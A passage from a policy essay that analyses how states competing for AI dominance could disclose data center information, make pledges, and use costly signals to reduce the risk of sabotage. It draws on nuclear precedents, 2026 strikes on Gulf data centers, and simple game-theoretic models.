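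Nuclear strategists have faced the same problem. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, complained that advocates of openness about nuclear weapons seldom ask whether it could weaken deterrence, and worried that some kinds of openness might set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely.

### What an attacker can't see from outside

Private researchers already find large data centers from satellite images, so disclosing a center's location gives a rival little new information. Other details are much harder to learn from a distance.

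| Information | What outsiders can already see | Help to an attacker | Reassurance to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a large site | Nearly everything | Little | Some |
| Number of chips and total power | A rough estimate | Little | A lot |
| Which site hosts the leading project | A guess, based on size | A lot | Some |
| Cooling design and power links | Fans and substations, but not which failure would stop the site | A lot | Almost none |
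| Staff names and shifts | A little, from job postings and social media | A lot | Almost none |
| Guards, alarms and network security | Fences | A lot | Almost none |
| Where the developer keeps saved copies of the model | Nothing | A lot | Almost none |

Most details that would help an attacker would not reassure a rival. A government that fears a Chinese bid for dominance needs to know how many chips a site has, but not which pump cools them. This eases the conflict between reassurance and security, as long as negotiators request only the information they need.

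Cooling and power are attractive targets because a site can't run without them. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants among the targets of an open cyberattack. They also expect covert saboteurs to recruit or extort insiders, and a staff list would show the saboteurs whom to approach.

The hardest case is whether to disclose which site hosts the leading project, because that information would both reassure rivals and help an attacker. Suppose an attacker can hit ten sites before the host responds, and each hit has an 80% chance of disabling the site.

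1. If the attacker can narrow the search to the 16 largest sites, its chance of hitting the right one is 10/16. The attack works with a probability of 0.625 × 0.8, or **50%**.
2. If a declaration names the site, the attack works with a probability of **80%**.

Those are the two values of s in the table at the start. A government could give a rival the chip count at all 16 sites without saying which one hosts the project, and s would stay at 50%.

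Some disclosures make sabotage less attractive to a rival. Developers can resume training from a saved copy of the model, so a government gains by telling its rival that copies exist in several places, as long as it doesn't say where.

### Inspectors and bombs in Iraq and Iran

The worst precedent for disclosure is Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States was trying to find out whether Saddam Hussein still had banned weapons while also helping his domestic opponents. According to Coe and Vaynman, the security service that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so interviewing its staff about weapons would have revealed how to get past the guards. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide a weapons program, but Saddam lived in them. The CIA placed people in some of the inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with coup plotters.

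Captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

On December 15, 1998, the head of the United Nations inspectors reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. American and British forces bombed Iraq from December 16 to 19. According to the Arms Control Association, they had received their orders on December 13 because both governments expected a negative report.

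Cohen (1998), in *Air Power against Iraq*, attributes the precise choice of targets to seven years of collecting and analyzing intelligence on Iraq. The assessment, published by the Washington Institute, also describes an unacknowledged aim of weakening the regime's hold on power, which would have meant killing members of the Republican Guard and the security service. WSWS (1999), a socialist news site hostile to the bombing, reports that the main targets were the units inspectors had eavesdropped on.

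This doesn't prove that the inspections made the bombing more effective. Cohen doesn't separate what inspectors learned from what satellites and aircraft saw, and WSWS is a partisan source. But the targets included some of what Iraq had tried to keep secret, which is what a host country fears from inspections.

The bombing also deprived the attackers of their best source of information. Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) describes the bombing as the death of the inspection body. According to Air University (2005), the departing inspectors could not account for nearly 32,000 chemical munitions. No inspectors returned until November 2002, and doubts about what Iraq might have done in the meantime contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

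Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency followed a similar course. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to report nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning and killed more than ten nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three of the sites on June 22. Iranian officials accused the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, of giving the attackers a pretext, and some accused the agency of passing information to Israel. Grossi replied that a decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with the agency's reports.

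The attackers probably learned little from inspections about where to aim. Western intelligence services had found the buried enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, and Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. But the agency's regular reports gave the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium, which may have helped planners decide which sites mattered most.

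The effect on inspections is much clearer. Iran suspended cooperation by law on July 2, and the agency's remaining inspectors left within days. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. An attacker that depends on inspections should count losing them as part of c. Countries that host inspectors will remember that bombs fell on both countries within a day or so of a critical report.

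### India and Pakistan's lists

India and Pakistan have told each other where their nuclear facilities are every year since 1992, even during several armed conflicts. The idea came from Pakistan's fear that India would destroy its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1988, the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so.

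Every January 1, under the agreement, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and other sites that hold significant amounts of radioactive material. The lists don't include layouts or staff numbers, and the agreement doesn't provide for inspections. Each government reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

Neither India nor Pakistan has attacked a listed site, even though they fought in Kashmir in 1999 and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. They exchanged lists again on January 1, 2026.

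It is hard to say how much credit the agreement deserves. Neither country had attacked the other's nuclear sites before 1988, and both now have nuclear weapons. Fallout from a damaged reactor could also drift back over the attacker, a risk that attacking a data center doesn't carry. The lists also leave out warhead storage sites, which each side most wants to hide.

Still, the lists are good evidence that hostile governments can exchange coordinates safely if those coordinates add little to what each side already knows. The lists barely change s, and because they don't reduce suspicion about what happens inside the buildings, p stays about the same. If they have prevented an attack, they probably did so by raising c, because an attacker would have to break a formal promise and could not claim to have hit the site by mistake.

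### Attacks on data centers in the 2026 Iran war

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure and predicts more such attacks. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings, cut power to the equipment, and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting, according to the Associated Press story *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026).

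Iran attacked Amazon again on April 1. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai too, but IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate* reports that the Dubai authorities denied it.

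After a June ceasefire collapsed, the Guards claimed on July 21 to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). According to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (2026, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*), Bloomberg later found damage at two Bahraini sites in satellite images, but the images did not show how severe it was.

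In September, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that some customers in both countries permanently lost data. The two sites had been offline for six months, about twice as long as it takes to train a leading model.

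These attacks are weak evidence about p, because Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and their American partners, disrupt daily life, and perhaps learn what the sites did for enemy forces. The attacks are stronger evidence about s. Data centers have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, not missiles, and they are too big to hide, so Iran didn't need a declaration to find them.

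Secrecy about customers did not protect the sites either. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it hit, because cloud companies don't publish lists of clients or say where each client's work runs. An attacker that can't tell civilian from military sites may hit both. A declaration that a site serves only civilians would make an attack on it harder to justify, which raises c, but would also draw attention to every large site without one.

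The Gulf sites were also much easier to reach than sites in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be. The attacks are therefore good evidence about how much damage a hit does, but weak evidence about whether China or the United States could land enough hits on the other's territory.

### Ways to tell a rival without helping it attack

The simplest safeguard is to publish only coarse data, such as regional chip totals. Delaying disclosure protects information about what happens inside a building, but not about the building itself, which stays where it is. A government could name the site that hosted a training run after the run had ended and the developer had copied the model elsewhere. The rival could then check this against its own record of the site's power use, but it would be too late for an attacker to stop the run.

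A neutral body could hold the detailed list and answer only narrow questions, such as whether it includes a particular building. But both sides would have to trust that body, and the CIA got inside the supposedly neutral inspection teams in Iraq. A central list would also be a target for spies. To reduce that risk, a government could split the encrypted list among five bodies so that at least three would have to cooperate to read it.

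Sealed lists avoid the need for a trusted holder. In 2019, the Princeton researchers Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a version for North Korea's nuclear sites. Applied to data centers, it could work like this:

1. The host writes an entry for each site, with its coordinates and number of chips, and adds a long random number to it.
2. It gives the rival a fingerprint of every entry. The random number stops the rival from finding sites by computing the fingerprints of likely coordinates.
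3. If the rival finds a suspicious building by itself, it names the coordinates.
4. The host must open the matching entry, and the rival checks it against the fingerprint.

If the building is a data center and the host has no matching entry, the rival has found an undeclared site. The host can't add it afterward, and the rival learns nothing about places it had not already found.

The rival could also open some entries at random and check them. If four of 40 entries understate the number of chips, opening eight gives a 61% chance of exposing at least one, while 32 entries stay sealed. A treaty would have to limit the number of challenges, or the rival could use them to search the map for sites. Each challenge would also reveal something about what the rival's satellites and spies can see.

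Sealed lists reassure slowly, because a government that has opened eight entries knows little about the rest. A rival already close to attacking would therefore probably want regional totals as well.

Promises not to attack could be tied to the lists, as they are in South Asia. Suppose the detailed list in the first example has raised s to 80% and lowered p to 8%. The rival still attacks because c is 10, but it would hold back if c were above 12.8. Suppose also that breaking a promise would cost the rival 8 if others could prove it was responsible, and that they could prove this half the time. The promise would then add 4 to c, raising it to 14. This would raise the threshold to 8.75%, slightly above p, so the rival would not attack.

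The weak point in this calculation is that sabotage can be hard to prove. Everybody can see a missile strike, but a government might blame a corrupted training run on a bug. A promise would therefore do more to deter bombing a data center than hacking one. This is a serious limitation because hackers are the more likely attackers.

Tying protection to the list also gives a government a reason to declare its sites, since unlisted sites get no protection. But a government planning to dominate others could protect its most dangerous project by listing it. Protection would therefore have to lapse for any site that refused inspection or broke agreed limits, and the two sides would then argue about whether a site had done so.

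Remote siting is a more awkward safeguard because it could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill many civilians. But a less deadly attack also has a lower c. If building in a desert lowers c from 10 to 7 and s is 50%, the threshold falls from 10% to 7%, and a rival at 8% that would have held back now attacks. An isolated site may also depend on one or two power lines, which raises s.

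The case for remote siting is therefore strongest if governments expect attacks anyway. If they mainly want to prevent attacks, they could build at a moderate distance from cities and give each site more than one source of power. Distance from the rival also matters. The Gulf had cheap energy and plenty of investment, but its data centers were within range of Iranian drones.

### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

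All of these safeguards are meant to keep disclosure from raising s. A government could instead lower s directly by protecting its data centers, but analysts disagree about whether it should.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects left vulnerable, compare protecting a data center to building missile defenses. The United States and the Soviet Union limited those defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival, so the paper recommends formal understandings not to fortify.

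They also doubt that fortification would work. Burying a data center could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the largest clusters underground is difficult, and so is adding chips later. Insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and Khoja add that diverting resources from research to protection would slow a developer racing for superintelligence.

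Mazarr takes the opposite view, as do Frelinger and Mueller in their "rideout" strategy. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, not because of a constant threat to strike first. He concludes that the United States should hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend and harden the rest, and build in spare capacity. It should also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike.

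The threshold rule gives each side a condition to meet. Suppose s is 80% for an exposed, fully declared project and 20% for a protected one.

| Policy | s | Rival holds back if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Leave projects exposed | 80% | 6.25% |
| Harden and disperse them | 20% | 25% |

Protecting a project quadruples the level of suspicion, p, at which a rival would sabotage it, so leaving the project exposed does more to prevent sabotage only if protection would more than quadruple p. A rival that puts p at 5% for an ordinary data center could raise it well above 20% if it saw the same company tunneling into a mountain. But protection that a government applies to all its critical infrastructure, including hospitals and power plants, probably wouldn't alarm anyone.

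The rule leaves out part of the case for vulnerability because it measures only the incentive to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to discourage the project itself. If a rival puts p at 20% but doesn't attack because the site is too well protected, the danger that worried the rival remains.

The construction years are the most dangerous time for Mazarr's policy. If a rival estimates p at 9%, its loss from holding back is 18.

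1. If it attacks while the new site is still exposed, s is 80% and it expects to lose 10 + 0.2 × 18, or **13.6**. It attacks.
2. If it waits until the site is finished, s is 20% and it expects to lose 10 + 0.8 × 18, or **24.4**. It holds back.

The rival can see the digging and knows that it will soon lose its chance to attack. Any government that wants to fortify its sites should first lower p, for instance by admitting inspectors during construction, or agree with its rival to build at the same pace. Governments may soon face this problem. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes.

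The measures on Mazarr's list also affect transparency very differently. A hardened building can still appear in a declaration, just as satellites could still count hardened missile silos. Concealment is incompatible with declarations and adds to the fear that the real project is somewhere else. Dispersal falls between the two, because small sites are harder to count and a project spread across many of them looks a lot like a hidden one.

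Spare capacity and backups may be the best protection, since they lower s without hiding anything or looking like preparation for war. Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told the Associated Press that losing one data center would matter relatively little to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave it with too little capacity. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon told its customers to move to other regions and restore what they could from remote backups.

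An AI developer could do the same with saved copies of its model, but every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Moving the training itself would be harder, because few sites have enough closely linked chips.

The two camps disagree mainly about what an AI project resembles. Protecting a missile silo was reassuring because it preserved a country's ability to retaliate, while missile defenses were alarming because they could let a country strike first without fearing retaliation. A data center that serves banks and hospitals is more like the silo, because protecting it threatens nobody. A cluster training a system meant to surpass every rival is more like the missile defense. Governments could therefore protect commercial data centers openly and agree to leave the largest training clusters unfortified. That would work only if the two kinds of site stayed different, but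 a company can use the same chips to serve customers one month and do AI research the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, which would let states stop a project together without bombing it. If it worked, governments could fortify a cluster against attack and still leave rivals a way to halt it. But each side would have to be sure the other could not use the switch alone, or the switch would become the easiest means of sabotage.

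## Pledging not to seek or use a decisive advantage

Declarations, notices and inspections can show a rival what an AI project consists of, but not what the government behind it will do if the project succeeds. For that, the rival has only the government's promises. States have made few such promises about AI, so the evidence on how well they would work comes mainly from a formal model, research on assurances between states in general, and what happened to older pledges.

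### Four promises

A government could promise not to build superintelligence, not to seek dominance through AI, not to use a dominant position to threaten another country's survival, or not to attack a rival's AI project. These promises address different fears, and a rival would discover some breaches much sooner than others.

| Promise | Fear it answers | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build superintelligence | Loss of control; falling too far behind | Very large training runs or automated AI research, early enough to respond unless the project is hidden |
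| Not to seek dominance with AI | A deliberate bid for a decisive strategic advantage | Leaked plans or secret weapons programs, which are hard to tell from ordinary competition |
| Not to use dominance against others' survival | Conquest or forced regime change | An attack or an ultimatum, probably too late to respond |
| Not to attack a rival's AI project | Sabotage | At once after a missile strike, perhaps never after a hack |

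Only the promise not to build superintelligence addresses the fear that developers will lose control. It is also the hardest to keep, because the US government would have to forbid US companies to build what several of them openly say they are trying to build, and lawyers would argue over what counts as superintelligence.

A promise not to seek dominance is easier to make but much vaguer. A government seeking dominance would buy chips and train better models, but so would one that only wanted its companies to sell more software. The promise would be easier to check if it ruled out specific projects, such as missile defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike or systems for tracking an enemy's nuclear submarines.

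Patell and Guest focus on a promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use a dominant position to threaten their survival. A country could keep this promise and still outgrow its rivals. They note that the United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. But any such promise has loopholes. The United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defense of another country, and Patell and Guest warn that a government could justify trampling a rival in the same way. A war over Taiwan would immediately raise the question of whether the promise applied, because China regards the island as part of its territory. Rivals might also use the negotiations to demand concessions that have little to do with their survival.

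The state that feels threatened makes the promise not to attack, which reassures the state with the project. The United States and China would each need to make and receive this promise.

### A mutual promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes a mutual promise of this kind and wants Washington to write it into formal doctrine, backed by public assurances and some transparency. The two governments could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that others don't conclude it means to subjugate them.

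A promise not to attack works by raising c, the cost of attacking. In the earlier example, where c was 10 and sabotage worked half the time, a promise that added 4 to c would raise the rival's threshold for attack from 10% to 14%, which is a useful margin. But the promise has the least effect on the governments most likely to break it. If the rival thinks its survival is at stake and puts the possible harm at 10,000 instead of 200, the same promise raises the threshold only from 0.2% to 0.28%.

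Mazarr answers that governments probably won't face such a moment, because biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for great intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI does help, people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might still act rashly.

American foreign policy writers also use "restraint" in another sense. In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Lonergan and Jensen argue that the United States should take on fewer military commitments abroad and put more effort into chips, energy and trade partnerships. In their view, nuclear deterrence protects the United States, so China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, and a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger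 the American homeland. They don't propose a pledge about AI dominance.

A government that believed this would have less to gain from dominating China, and Beijing might find that more reassuring than a signed promise. However, Lonergan and Jensen also recommend regulating AI companies lightly and replacing soldiers with AI-enabled drones, which Beijing could easily mistake for racing. The next president could also drop the strategy.

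### Why words are weak evidence

Political scientists call a statement that costs nothing to make "cheap talk." It is weak evidence because an aggressive government would make it too.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 9% chance that a government is aggressive, and that 90% of restrained governments and 80% of aggressive ones would make a promise if asked. If the government makes the promise, the rival's estimate falls to 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.819), or about 8%. If it refuses, the estimate rises to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.091), or about 17%. So a promise that aggressive governments would make almost as readily as restrained ones barely reassures a rival, but refusing to make it can be alarming. A rival that would attack if its estimate exceeded 10% would hold back after the promise and attack after the refusal.

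A promise carries more weight if breaking it costs something. The usual cost is to reputation: other governments stop trusting the state, and voters may punish its leaders. Political scientists call this "tying hands," because the state pays nothing if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest adapted a standard model of such promises to AI. Their game has two players, called here the leader and the rival:

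1. Chance decides whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, but the rival doesn't.
2. The leader can promise not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. Breaking the promise would cost it m.
3. The rival hears the promise and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
4. If the rival holds back, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it costs the rival V, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains G, minus m if it had promised. A restrained leader gains nothing. If the leader doesn't exploit the advantage, neither side gains or loses.

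The way to solve the game is to start from the end. An aggressive leader that has made the promise gets G − m if it breaks it and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if

**m ≥ G**

A restrained leader always keeps the promise, since breaking it would bring the penalty and no gain. If m is at least G, the rival knows that neither kind of leader will exploit the advantage, so it has no reason to attack. Both kinds of leader then make the promise, because the rival would attack a leader that refused.

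If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and the damage to its reputation is 20, breaking the promise leaves it 80 better off. The rival can work this out too, so the promise doesn't change its estimate of the chance that the leader is aggressive. It still attacks if that chance multiplied by V is more than c. To make the promise hold, the leader would have to put another 80 at risk, such as money or chips.

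The rival also can't tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces. An aggressive leader wants to avoid an attack at least as much as a restrained one does, because it has a prize to protect, so it always makes the same promise. A promise with a high enough m instead works by binding aggressive leaders.

Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up, that it would rather go to war now than make a promise it had to keep. It would then refuse to promise, which would reveal its aims. This requires m to be at least G + c, or 110 if c is 10, and the leader to expect at least as much harm from an unused advantage as from the war. Few governments are likely to meet these conditions.

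### When the balance of power changes

In this game, m is what the leader would lose by breaking its promise after gaining its advantage, which may be much less than it would lose today. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose trading partners could punish a broken promise with sanctions that cost the United States $600 billion, about 2% of its economy. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sanctions would cost 0.2% of it.

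Governments punish one another for broken pledges over time, by refusing later loans or treaties. This works only if the offender still needs them, and a state that could impose its will on everyone else might not. Punishment at home is also doubtful, because American voters may not mind a president breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seems to benefit. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, since leaders might rather preside over an admired and prosperous country than rule the world as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

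The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of whether a country would refrain from using a decisive advantage. The United States did not use its weapons to subjugate the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, so the monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

If Mazarr is right that advantages will arrive gradually, the problem is less severe. Suppose the gain of 100 came in ten steps of 10, and other countries could still punish a state that exploited any one of them by imposing a loss of 20. Exploiting a single step would then not be worthwhile. The threat of punishment would fail, however, if the state could quietly wait until it had all ten advantages and then use them together.

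### When leaders change

A promise can also fail because the people who made it leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because the state's "type" in the game changes from restrained to aggressive. They suspect that rivals may expect this shift as dominance comes within reach, because no official has ever held that much power.

Suppose the rival is sure that today's leaders are restrained, and p is the chance that they or their successors will be aggressive by the time they could exploit an advantage. If an attack always works, the threshold rule means that the rival holds back only if p ≤ c/V, which is 5% when c is 10 and V is 200. If the chance of a shift is 2% a year, p is about 4% after two years and 6% after three. The rival would therefore hold back if it expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage in two years, but would attack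 if it expected this in three years, even though it trusts the current president completely.

Such a shift is plausible. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after reaching it, because a new president thought it was a bad deal.

The condition applies only if the promise is too weak to restrain an aggressive government, as it is when the reputational penalty for breaking it is 20. A penalty of 100 would restrain new leaders as well as old ones, unless the new ones wanted dominance more or cared less about the penalty. So the type-shift problem is another reason to raise m, ideally by enough to leave a wide margin.

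Repeating a promise also helps reassure rivals. Patell and Guest point out that continuing diplomacy gives a rival fresh evidence about the current leaders. If each new president had to renew the promise within a month of taking office, a refusal would warn the rival early. Regular talks would also help the government making the promise learn whether rivals believe it, which it might otherwise discover only after an attack.

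### Why partial reassurance may be enough

The model covers the hardest case, in which the rival is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments are much less certain. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: whether AI can deliver such an advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to dominate others.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage if it had one, and would attack if its overall estimate of the danger were above 10%. If the rival is certain that such an advantage is possible and that the United States would get it, a pledge has to lower the 60% to 10% to prevent an attack. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and a 40% chance that the United States would then get it, its overall estimate is 0.5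 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%, and the pledge only has to lower the 60% to 50%.

This margin can disappear as AI improves. If the rival's first two estimates rose to 90% and 80%, the pledge would have to bring the last one below 14%. A pledge that reassures a rival this year may therefore not be enough two years later, even if nobody has broken it.

The game also assumes that every aggressive leader wants dominance equally. Suppose the rival sees an 88% chance that the other government has no interest in dominance, a 6% chance that it would gain 15 from it and a 6% chance that it would gain 100. Without a promise, the chance of harm is 12%. A promise with a penalty of 20 for breaking it would deter the government that would gain 15, which lowers the chance of harm to 6%. So a weak promise can be enough to prevent an attack even though it wouldn't stop the most ambitious leaders.

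An advantage might also be temporary. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs the pledge to hold only until then.

Some evidence from outside AI supports pledges. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, on East Asia, which concluded that the prospect of a damaged reputation can make assurances credible. This suggests that there is some penalty for breaking a pledge, but not that the penalty could come close to the value of dominance. A survey also can't easily measure how people would treat a state that no longer needed their goodwill.

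A reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021). Rivals may be more willing to trust a state that has held back before, and such a state has more reputation to lose. The American record is mixed. Lonergan and Jensen note that the first year of President Trump's second term included overseas raids and threats to seize territory, and the United States has bombed Iran in two successive years. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and has never broken that promise, but some American officials still doubt it.

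### What leaders have said

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and their governments described the talks differently. China's state news agency reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI always stays under human control (Xiong, 2026). Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence." The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the remark was not an offer to limit superintelligence.

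Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

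Neither account includes any of the four promises. Keeping humans involved in military decisions might prevent an accidental war, and Xi's remark relates to the fear of losing control. But a human could still order an attack on a rival's data centers or a bid for dominance. A breach would also be very hard to detect, since an officer who approves an AI's plan in two seconds is technically involved.

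Trump and Xi disagreed about regulation, with Trump warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). However, their governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, where they could discuss a pledge, and to open a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

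Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, governments and companies signed a declaration that the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists nine governments as signers, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

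The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments address the fear of losing control of AI and give Beijing a public promise from two leading American laboratories. But a rival couldn't see from outside whether a shutdown mechanism worked. The French safety group CeSIA also says the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No signer promised to refrain from seeking dominance or sabotaging a rival.

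Other official statements suggest that the United States does seek an advantage over its rivals. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and describes a race for global dominance in AI. The administration's National Security Strategy, which Lonergan and Jensen quote, states that AI "will decide the future of military power." In the interview about the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week.

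Public statements about winning dominance don't bind a government either, and officials often make them to please voters or win budgets. But they can easily outweigh a promise. Suppose 90% of aggressive governments and 60% of restrained ones would make such statements. The rival whose estimate that the government was aggressive fell from 9% to about 8% after a promise would raise it to about 12% after hearing one, which is above its threshold for attack. A government that wanted rivals to believe its promise would also have to change what it tells its own voters, and that might be harder than signing the promise.

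## Costly signals and binding limits

A government that expects to dominate the world has little reason to fear a bad reputation, so a rival may want more than its word. The government can accept a loss now, deposit something it will lose if it breaks its promise, or give up the means of breaking it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. No government has used costly signals to show restraint with AI, so the case for them rests on a formal model and on proposals. The closest real example is a delay that the company Anthropic announced in November 2026.

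### Three ways to pay

In the classification Patell and Guest use, a reputational penalty is one of four kinds of cost, and a state incurs it only if it breaks its promise. The other three differ in when the state pays and whether it can recover the money.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Standard example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Scrapping 100,000 H100 chips, worth about $3 billion |
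| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | Lending part of a national computing cluster to foreign scientists every year |
| Reducible | Now, but its later actions can recover the cost | Building bomb shelters | Keeping chips abroad, where the host can seize them if the state breaks its promise |

The standard examples of costly signals come from research on threats. Bomb shelters suggest that a state is ready to fight, because they are most useful in a war. To signal restraint, a state must accept a cost that it recovers by keeping the peace.

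### Why burning money fails

Patell and Guest's game can be used to test a sunk cost as a signal. As before, dominance is worth G to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and each side loses c if the rival attacks. The leader can now make a nonrefundable payment of m at the start. Suppose the rival attacks any leader that doesn't pay.

1. A restrained leader loses m if it pays and c if it doesn't, so it pays only if m is at most c.
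2. An aggressive leader that pays will later exploit its advantage and end up with G − m. If it doesn't pay, it loses c. It therefore pays as long as m is at most G + c.
3. The payment separates the two only if the restrained leader pays and the aggressive one refuses, which requires **G + c ≤ m ≤ c**. That is impossible if G is above zero.

With G at 100 and c at 10, a restrained leader would pay up to 10 for peace and an aggressive one up to 110. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive leader from pretending to be restrained would therefore deter a restrained leader too. A payment of 50 would even indicate that the leader is aggressive, because in this model only an aggressive leader would value peace that highly.

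Installment costs fail for the same reason. The state owes them whether or not it keeps its promise, so they don't change what it wants to do once it has the advantage.

The result assumes, among other things, that a restrained leader gains nothing from the project except peace. Suppose AI would also bring that leader medical and economic benefits worth 150, while an aggressive leader cares only about dominance, worth 100. The restrained leader would then pay up to 160 and the aggressive one up to 110, so a payment of 130 would show that a leader was restrained. But most aggressive governments also want cures and growth, and one that valued them as highly as a restrained government did would pay at least as much.

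The model also assumes that war is equally costly to both kinds of leader. If a restrained leader put the cost of war at 150 and an aggressive one at 10, a payment between 110 and 150 would distinguish them. But the rival would have to know these costs for the same leaders whose motives it was trying to discover.

Uncertainty about the prize makes less difference. If an aggressive leader had only a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, dominance would be worth 5 to it on average, and it would give up as much as 15. That is closer to the restrained leader's limit of 10, but still above it.

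The most useful assumption to relax is that a restrained leader and an aggressive one lose the same amount from the same act. If each canceled a weapon useful only for a first strike, the restrained leader would lose almost nothing, but the aggressive one could lose much of its prize. A government therefore reassures a rival better by giving up things that only an aggressor would miss than by spending heavily on a gesture.

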